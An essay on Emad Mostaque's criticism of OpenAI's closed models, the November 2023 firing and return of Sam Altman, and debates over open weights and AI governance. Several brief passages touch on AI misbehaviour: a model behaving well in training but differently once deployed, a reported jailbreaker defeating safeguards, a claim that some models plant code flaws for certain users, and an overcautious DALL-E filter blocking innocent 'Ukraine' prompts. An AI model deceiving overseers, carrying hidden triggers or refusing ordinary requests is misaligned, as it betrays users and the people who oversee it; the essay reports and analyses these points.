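# Emad Mostaque's criticism of OpenAI and his response to the November 2023 board crisis

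## Mostaque, OpenAI and the five days of November 2023

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi businessman who co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was its chief executive until March 2024. While in that role, he regularly criticised OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for keeping its models closed, and argued more broadly that a few people should not control powerful AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. Mostaque posted support for OpenAI's staff that week and later used the episode as evidence for his argument. How well it supports that argument depends largely on what happened at OpenAI and why the directors acted, and the people involved still disagree about the directors' reasons.

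Mostaque came to AI from finance. He studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford, then managed hedge fund money, traded crude oil and advised governments on the Middle East. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and Cyrus Hodes led a project to help governments use large data sets to make decisions. In late 2020 the two founded Stability AI, at first with their own money. Stable Diffusion grew out of work by researchers at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University. Stability supplied computing power, and several of the researchers later joined the company.

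### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, its parameters or "weights", and whoever has the file can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its training data and code stay private. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is an open-weight model. People ran it on their own graphics cards and retrained it on their own pictures, some removed its safety filter, and Stability could not recall the copies.

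Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service and on its owner's terms. Users of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, sent written descriptions to OpenAI's computers and received pictures back. OpenAI kept the weights, so it could refuse a request, ban a user, change the price or withdraw the model.

By late 2023 Stability and OpenAI both offered image generators and language models, and competed for many of the same customers, researchers and investors. Investors had valued Stability at about $1 billion in October 2022; a year later OpenAI's valuation was about $80 billion. Mostaque had a commercial interest in criticising OpenAI, since customers who decided against depending on a closed model might choose Stability instead.

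### How OpenAI was governed in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed, so they created a commercial company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times their stake for the first round of investors, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

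OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for holding the company to that mission and could dismiss its chief executive. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. Altman presented these rules as safeguards to the US Senate in May 2023, testifying that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, that every director owed a duty to the mission and that independent directors held no equity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts and former employees opposing a later plan to restructure OpenAI, quotes this testimony at length.

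Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and provided its computers, but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that investors, unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, could not vote the directors out. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the directors could act unilaterally, but that investors still had a lot of influence simply because they provided the capital.

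Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board to six. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough. (The structure has changed since. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now a foundation that still appoints the company's board, but since October 2025 the company has issued conventional stock without the old profit caps.)

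### The five days

On Friday 17 November the three independent directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman over a video call. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a review that had concluded Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news about a minute before the public did.

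On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass. In testimony reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that the directors also privately considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He did not know which side approached the other first. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were more favourable. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

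Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella said that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and that any of their colleagues would be welcome too. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. According to Confino, more than 700 of roughly 750 staff had signed by that evening. Later accounts usually give 745 of about 770, or 97 per cent. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly for his part in the firing.

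It is unclear how spontaneous the revolt was. Many employees held equity, and a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was at risk. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to denounce "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman says he meant to accept his dismissal until others fought back. thezvi noted in the blog commentary *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation gives a different account. Its reporters described Altman at home in San Francisco, planning his return with lawyers and a communications consultant.

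At one meeting after the firing, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a formal case, since the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to the company's survival. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

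The two sides reached agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in California (22 November in Europe). Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. On 29 November Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* and added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

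The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes this to "superstakeholders". OpenAI had limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but it had promised a share of future profits to its staff and to Microsoft, and it could not operate without either.

### Why the directors fired Altman

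Outsiders who commented during those five days, including Mostaque, had little more to go on than the phrase about candour. Journalists reported that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly, and later reported on a research project called Q*. Many people came to describe the crisis as a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry. There was already some evidence against that reading. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Shear denied that a specific disagreement over safety had led to the firing.

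The first formal findings came in March 2024. Taylor and Summers had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the directors fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

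That last phrase does not acquit Altman, because conduct may justify dismissing a chief executive without making it compulsory. The two directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI released only the summary, and according to the New Yorker no written report of the investigation ever came out.

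Toner gave a much more specific account in May 2024. She said Altman had kept information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him and supplied screenshots to support their complaints.

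I think this conflicts with WilmerHale's finding on safety much less than it seems to. WilmerHale rejected the complaint that a product was dangerous as a motive, but not the complaint that the chief executive could not be relied on to tell the directors how the company had checked the product.

Toner was making the second. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing, shows how closely the two can be connected. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, later sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers had asked him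 to assume those facts, and the evidence for them is weaker than his answer might suggest.

Much of what is public about that evidence comes from Sutskever, who testified under oath on 1 October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

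The memo looked less solid after OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her second-hand claim that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, without checking it with the colleague who was her source. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through OpenAI's safety board, or whether Altman had opposed this. He did not withdraw his view of Altman, but he said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also said the process was "rushed", which WilmerHale agrees with, and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

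Musk's suit came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and jurors heard from most of the people involved. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's statement that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever explained that he had changed sides in 2023 to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not mean he had decided he was wrong about Altman.

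Altman denied the charge. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

The testimony against Altman is consistent, and Murati's is significant because she made under oath, in her own words, the complaint that Sutskever had earlier passed on for her. But the four witnesses are not independent, since the directors relied in part on Sutskever's memo and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. It is well established that the directors acted because they distrusted Altman, but much less certain that each incident behind their distrust happened as they believed.

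The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. Even a ruling on the merits might have left the question open, because Musk's complaint concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit.

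## His case against closed models, and the case for them

Ten months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, Mostaque criticized the company for how it controlled access to its models. In *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, an interview with him for the technology news site Sifted, Smith (2023) described OpenAI's approach as "gated". OpenAI charged for DALL-E, refused prompts containing certain words and did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including Ukraine. Mostaque called this "fundamentally wrong".

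Smith's headline applies the phrase to OpenAI's conduct in general, but Mostaque immediately went on to discuss Ukraine. He said that if OpenAI were the only company with an image model, an entire country under attack would have no access to such tools. In January 2023 this was hypothetical, because Ukrainians could download Stable Diffusion for free. His argument is about a future in which most people depend on a few closed models, and he was still using Ukraine to illustrate it in 2026.

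### Mostaque's three complaints

Mostaque complains that users cannot inspect closed models, that the models' owners can cut off people's access, and that a technology he regards as public infrastructure ends up serving corporate aims.

The complaint about inspection grew stronger in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In the model's 98-page technical report, OpenAI gave no details of its size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected suggestions that the company rename itself ClosedAI. Mostaque offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI, and changed a link in his Twitter profile to read "actuallyopenai.com". In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Last Economy* (2025), he compared AI models to new employees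 whose schooling and loyalties the employer does not know.

Open weights only partly answer this complaint, because nobody can tell from them what data the model was trained on or how it will behave in every situation. Stability did name its data sets, which Mostaque told Smith nobody else was doing. But he acknowledged the difficulty in a mid-2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, recorded in Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and he said that Chinese models put security flaws into code if the user claims to be Uyghur, and asked how anyone would notice.

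Mostaque usually says he released Stable Diffusion because the owners of closed models can cut people off. In April 2026, in Into the Impossible's *The Models They'll Never Release to the Public*, he imagined a future that runs on AI models, where the models' owners could exclude anyone. Open weights make a clear difference here, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

His complaint about corporate aims is broader. Companies train models on material that everyone has put on the internet, he argues, and then privatise the result. Competition for money and users pushes them to cut corners and eventually to manipulate people, a process he calls the "revenue evil curve". He would rather treat AI like a telephone network, with a utility in each country and a personal assistant for everyone. (Artists were already suing Stability over its training data when Smith interviewed him, so giving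 a model away does not satisfy everyone whose work went into it.)

His example in the 2025 interview was Altman's plan to let adults use ChatGPT for sexual content, which Mostaque thought would increase engagement but harm society. The example is awkward for him because he praised Stable Diffusion in the same interview for letting people "generate anything effectively". When some of them used it to make pornography and deepfakes, he had replied that a percentage of people are "simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". A company that releases an image model without enforceable limits has also declined to judge what people do with it, though Mostaque could say that OpenAI would be profiting from the content.

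### What OpenAI blocked in Ukraine

Mostaque said in 2025 that OpenAI had banned "all Ukrainians and Ukrainian content" from DALL-E for six months, and that nobody knew why. His claim combines two restrictions that had different causes.

One was a filter on the word "Ukraine". In August 2022 a DALL-E user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Ukraine prohibited as a keyword*, that asking for a portrait of a Ukrainian person had triggered a warning. The names of France, Canada and other countries had not triggered warnings. The same user had also received warnings for the painter Camille Pissarro and the poet Emily Dickinson, apparently because the filter found rude words inside their names. OpenAI prohibited violent and political images at the time. It acknowledged on its help page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, that innocent prompts would sometimes trigger the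 filter, which it had built "to err on the side of caution". The most likely explanation is that a crude filter treated a country at war as a sensitive subject. Vice reported that OpenAI had lifted the ban on the word by early 2023.

OpenAI also refused to serve people in Ukraine, which was on the same list of blocked countries as Russia, Belarus and Iran. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, said the reasons were unknown, according to Mezha Media. OpenAI told journalists only that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to operate there in a way consistent with its mission.

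OpenAI gave the ministry a more specific answer. According to Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine*, which relied on Bornyakov's comments to Forbes, sanctions obliged OpenAI to block Crimea and the Russian-occupied parts of Luhansk and Donetsk. The company could not tell users there from users elsewhere in Ukraine, so it blocked them all. This account is second-hand, but it fits Ukrinform's report, *Ukraine removed from list of countries where Chat GPT is not available*, that OpenAI opened ChatGPT in February 2023 to the whole country except the occupied territories.

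Mostaque's "six months" is about right for the block on users, if the block applied to DALL-E from the start of the public beta in July 2022. He is wrong that nobody knows the reason. He now suggests that OpenAI's treatment of Ukraine led Stability to build Stable Diffusion, which is doubtful. In May 2022 hardly anyone in any country could use DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) promised to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. The forum complaint dates from the month Stability released its own model, and the researchers in Germany had started the underlying work well before.

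The sanctions explanation supports his argument better than an unexplained ban would, because it requires no ill will towards Ukrainians. OpenAI was trying to comply with sanctions on a few regions, and it excluded the whole country because it had no way to block only those regions. The Ukrainian government needed official letters, calls and a meeting with OpenAI's management to reverse this, according to its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. A smaller country might not have got the meeting. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company solved the problem within months by finding a better way to locate users, without releasing any model weights.

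### Why OpenAI restricts access

OpenAI's models were not always closed. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, worried that people would use it for phishing or disinformation. It released progressively larger versions, saw little misuse and then published the full weights. In 2020 it offered access to GPT-3 only through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back.

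OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an API instead of releasing the weights. The revenue would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except larger companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of an API, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications.

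The argument about running costs was weak for image models, since Stable Diffusion was a two-gigabyte file that ran on a consumer graphics card. Training costs are a better argument. By 2024 OpenAI was writing about highly capable models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, and a company that gives such a model away has to recover the money some other way.

OpenAI's best evidence for closed models is its record of interrupting misuse. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would never have seen them. In February 2026 the company banned accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. Its operators had used ChatGPT to translate and write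 posts, and to produce batches of comments for accounts that appeared to come from different parts of the world, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian propagandists* (2026). A closed model's owner can clearly interrupt this kind of activity, but it is less clear how much harm this prevents, because a banned propagandist can switch to an open-weight model.

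In 2023, OpenAI kept its models closed more for competitive reasons than for safety. Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that March that the company had been "flat out" wrong about openness, because AGI would be too potent to share. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), published the following month, he granted that open models prevent power from concentrating among their builders, though he thought it would be irresponsible to open powerful future ones. He therefore accepted Mostaque's main reason for openness but disagreed with him about when the dangers outweigh it.

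Mostaque also had commercial reasons to favour open models. Openness was Stability's pitch to investors, who had put in $101 million in October 2022, though he said they were not applying commercial pressure to the company. He told Smith that Stable Diffusion would stay free while businesses paid for a more scalable and personalised service through an API. He predicted that people in India, Thailand and elsewhere would mostly use Stability's models instead of "gated" ones. He was also pleased to have an exclusive licence to the archive of the Bollywood producer Eros, which seems inconsistent with his objection to privatising shared culture.

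### Misuse of open and closed image models

The gravest misuse of open-weight image models is the production of child sexual abuse material. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that offenders were using these models because they could run them offline and retrain them on pictures of real victims. The problem has since spread to video. The charity's analysts found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These totals cover every kind of model, so they do not show how much open release contributed. But an offender needs a model's weights to retrain it at home, and once he has them, its maker cannot see or stop what he does.

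Closed image models have a mixed record of blocking political images. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of US election candidates (Desmarais, 2024). Many of those requests may have been harmless jokes, and the count leaves out whatever got past the filter. Greene et al. (2025) tested several commercial image generators with prompts based on news headlines and found that it was rare for more than one platform to block the same prompt. OpenAI's system often removed a politician's name from a prompt instead of refusing it. Greene et al. concluded that people could still use these products to make misleading political images as events unfolded.

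An owner's willingness to correct a model matters as much as its ability to do so. In January 2026 people used Grok, the closed chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. xAI's loose rules had allowed this, and the company tightened them after an outcry. Stability could not do the same with Stable Diffusion. The evidence on image models therefore supports OpenAI's claim that a closed model is easier to correct, but not the assumption that its owner will correct it promptly or want to.

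### The pause letter and open release

In March 2023, Mostaque signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Semafor reported that he did not agree with everything in the letter, but thought it unsafe to race so fast to build something its own creators considered a possible existential risk. He has since wrongly recalled being the only AI chief executive to sign; Fortune (2023) also listed Connor Leahy, who ran the AI lab Conjecture. Mostaque and Altman both later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

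Signing the letter did not contradict his own releases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the pause applied only to models larger than GPT-4. Stability was training nothing on that scale, so the pause would have had little effect on his company. A commentator in The CyberWire's *Tech leaders call for a pause in advanced AI research* suspected that many of the letter's backers wanted time for their own companies to catch up with OpenAI. Stability would have benefited from that time, though nobody has shown that this was why he signed.

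By 2026 he had conceded much more. Yampolskiy argued in their debate that giving everyone an AI agent that nobody understands or controls would make everyone less safe. Mostaque said he agreed, "but on the flip side, it's coming anyway". The host then asked whether he would rather permanently end all frontier training or release the weights of every frontier model, and he chose to end the training. But he no longer believed a pause was practical, because developers could now train dangerous models with less computing power than the limits discussed a few years earlier.

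Mostaque's answer is to concentrate on defence. He said that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had recently used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because the makers of the best closed models restrict what those models can do in cybersecurity. He described his current products to Yampolskiy as "narrow tools" that do the work of civil servants, doctors and lawyers.

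Mostaque's position had changed considerably since the Sifted interview. In 2023 he argued that wide access was good, but by 2026 he was arguing that it was unavoidable and said he would halt the most powerful models if he could. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had also predicted that frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely, but it valued delay because the companies that run critical infrastructure could use the time to prepare. They now disagree mostly about how long such a delay lasts and whether anyone uses it well.

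### OpenAI's return to open-weight models

OpenAI has moved some way towards Mostaque's position. It had never stopped releasing weights altogether, and its speech-recognition model Whisper, for instance, is open-weight. In spring 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for the company's first open language model since GPT-2. He explained, in the statement quoted by Willison (2025), that customers wanted to adapt models to specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. These are practical versions of Mostaque's complaint about dependence.

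OpenAI released two open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI kept its flagship language models and its image generators closed. Mostaque's complaint three months later that users do not know what is inside ChatGPT was therefore still accurate.

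## What Mostaque said during the crisis and the lessons he drew

Mostaque first responded to the crisis with a friendly post on X, a "note of support for friends @OpenAI" that called the staff "talent-dense" and did not criticise the company. Techmeme, a technology news aggregator, listed his account among the reactions to the firing.

Mostaque could well have repeated his March offer to match OpenAI employees' salaries when almost all of them were threatening to leave. Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of researchers who resigned, but no similar offer from Mostaque that week has come to light. He may have thought it in poor taste, or he may have had little to offer. A week later, *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reported that investors were pressing him to resign.

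In a live audio conversation on X with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPRIZE competitions, Mostaque explained what he thought the crisis meant. Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?* (2023) is the 54-minute podcast version, released on 22 November. It is unclear whether the two men spoke before the deal for Altman's return, when the company might still have fallen apart, or after it, when Mostaque would have known that the staff had won. The release date doesn't settle this, because it was already 22 November in Europe when the deal came.

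The fullest written account of the conversation is Ray Data Co's *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?*, a timestamped summary that appears to be machine-generated. This account of his argument relies on it, so his exact words are uncertain.

### An unelected board

Mostaque objected that a handful of unelected directors were making decisions about a technology that could upend society, which he called anti-democratic. He also thought they were doing it badly, and said a teenage sorority had better politics.

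The directors' power was at least as great as he suggested. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's board, which had six members before the firing, might also decide when the company had achieved AGI. That decision had commercial consequences, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology OpenAI developed before AGI.

However, OpenAI's founders had created the nonprofit board because they too were worried about concentrated control. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in 2015 they had considered a government project, which they thought unfeasible, and a venture-funded startup, which they rejected because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. Platformer thought the directors had botched their role, but that someone still had to manage the tensions the founders had foreseen.

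Mostaque would presumably reply that the founders had only replaced one small group with another. The directors owed a duty to humanity, but the public could not choose them, dismiss them or even find out why they had acted. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the people who defeated the directors. Nobody had elected OpenAI's staff, its investors or Microsoft, and the new board was no more democratic than the old one.

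When Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024, he claimed that his shares carried a majority of the votes and full control of the board, according to Silicon Republic. If so, Stability's directors had less power over their chief executive than OpenAI's did.

### Aligning a board and aligning an AI

Mostaque then asked how anyone could align AI with humanity's interests if a company could not align its board with its employees, a memorable but weak comparison.

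In AI research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers reward the behaviour they can observe during training, but they cannot simply inspect the system to see what goals it has acquired, so a system that behaves well in training might act differently once people use it. OpenAI's directors and employees did not have this difficulty with each other. The employees put their demands in a letter, which the directors understood and rejected. Complete agreement within OpenAI would not have made the technical problem any easier.

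The directors were also not supposed to share the employees' interests. Many employees had money at stake, while the directors' duty was to the mission. A board that always agreed with the staff could not restrain the company when the staff's interests conflicted with the public's. The line between board and staff was also blurred, because Sutskever had voted for the firing and then signed the employees' letter.

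Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, separated the two problems in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He imagined a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs, so that about ten artificial minds decide almost everything. He said that at present nobody decides what values those minds have, because the alignment problem is unsolved. An elected board could decide what values it wanted an AI to have, but it would still need a reliable way to instil them.

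Mostaque made a better connection between companies and AI later in the conversation, when he described alignment as a question of the objective function, the quantity that engineers set a system to maximise. YouTube's engineers set its recommendation software to maximise engagement, and in his view this unintentionally served extremists. He thought persuasive AI that serves advertisements was a more realistic danger than killer robots.

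The YouTube example is less clear-cut than he suggested. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked what people watched in 2020 and found that recommendations rarely led users to extremist channels unless they already followed such channels. But YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the study cannot rule out earlier harm. He is still right that a company's managers choose what its AI maximises and that commercial pressure affects the choice. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, while promising that the ads would not influence the answers.

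Better governance could therefore help prevent a company from choosing a harmful objective, but it would not by itself prevent an AI from learning an objective its developers did not choose, the problem that most worries many alignment researchers.

### Fear of AGI and central authority

Mostaque told Diamandis that fear of AGI had "hijacked" the debate about AI safety. If a technology might kill everyone, people invoke the precautionary principle, which favours restricting it until someone shows that it is safe. Only a central authority can enforce restrictions on that scale, so power moves to governments and the few companies they approve. He wanted to separate governance, or who controls AI, from the question of how dangerous it is.

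Altman had given him some grounds for this in May 2023, when he proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. OpenAI could probably meet licensing requirements more easily than a small competitor could. But not everyone who fears AGI wants power in fewer hands. Kokotajlo, who described ten minds deciding everything, was warning about concentrated control as well as unaligned AI.

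Mostaque shared the fear. Six months before the conversation he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. In a later interview with Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent. He said he would lower his estimate if a model came out that could withstand Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who gets round the safeguards of new models within seconds. He still wanted to respond to the danger by spreading AI widely, with an open-source "policy engine" for every government and AI for everyone. He evidently no longer needed to play down the risk of AGI to argue for decentralised AI.

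The crisis gives only limited support to Mostaque's proposal to separate governance from safety. The directors' distrust of Altman seems like a governance issue, but by Toner's account it included distrust of what he told them about safety processes, so the two are hard to separate.

According to Ray Data Co, Mostaque also said that OpenAI's document on the road to AGI predicted that democracy would probably not survive. The closest match is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, which makes no such prediction. In it, OpenAI warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, and hoped that access to AGI and its governance would be widely shared. Either Mostaque exaggerated what the document said or Ray Data Co's summary misreported him.

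### Whether GPT-4 had already leaked

Mostaque argued that containing AI was impossible, claiming that China and Russia already had GPT-4's weights because someone had downloaded them onto a USB drive. Ray Data Co noted that he offered no evidence for this, and none has appeared since.

Theft was possible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". This second-hand claim is about what a state could do and doesn't show that anyone stole GPT-4. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems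 where the company built and stored its models.

Even if the claim were true, it would not show that containment was pointless. An intelligence service that steals a model has reasons to keep it secret, so a criminal gang or a lone extremist would still have no copy. The natural response to the theft of weights is better security, so Mostaque needed more than the theft to justify open release. He had two further arguments for it.

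Mostaque argued that the technology is simple. He said a programmer known as lucidrains had recreated PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, in 206 lines of Python. But those lines described only the model's architecture, and training a working PaLM would still have cost an enormous amount. Mostaque acknowledged this when he said the hard parts were structuring the data and running the supercomputers. A government that wanted to contain AI could therefore try to control the supercomputers.

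He also argued that supercomputers would soon matter much less. He called them a shortcut for bad-quality data, and expected better data and training distributed across many separate machines to make centralisation obsolete. The leading companies have instead built far larger data centres. His forecast of what small models could do was much more accurate.

### GPT-4 on a phone

Mostaque made the ambitious prediction that models of GPT-4's level would run on smartphones within 12 to 18 months, or between November 2024 and May 2025. A model with four billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up two gigabytes, and a phone with eight gigabytes of memory has little room for anything much larger. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but outside estimates exceed a trillion parameters, so a model hundreds of times smaller would have to perform as well.

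Five months later Microsoft had Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, running on an iPhone. It scored 69 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with GPT-4's 86 per cent. In April 2025, just inside Mostaque's deadline, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-4B, which was much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4. An updated version that August correctly answered about two thirds of the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with GPT-4's 39 per cent.

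Ray Data Co judged that the forecast had "not fully materialized", without giving a reason. That judgment is right about general knowledge, because a two-gigabyte file can hold far fewer facts than GPT-4 could. These small models also reach their best scores by writing long chains of reasoning, which is slow on a phone and drains the battery. But Mostaque was right to within a few months about mathematics and scientific reasoning.

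Therefore, no company or government could have kept GPT-4's abilities in these subjects scarce for long by guarding its weights. The same may not be true of the most capable models at any given time, because their developers have built better ones by the time small models catch up.

### National models and published data

Mostaque wanted regulators to pay more attention to a model's training data than to its outputs. He proposed standards for that data, similar to the rules on listing ingredients in food. He argued that a model trained on good data that contains nothing about anthrax will not produce instructions for making it.

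Later research partly supports him. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Extensive attempts to retrain the models did not give them this knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities. Such filtering is particularly valuable for open-weight models, whose makers cannot correct them after release. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also harder where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, because a model without knowledge of security flaws cannot help fix them.

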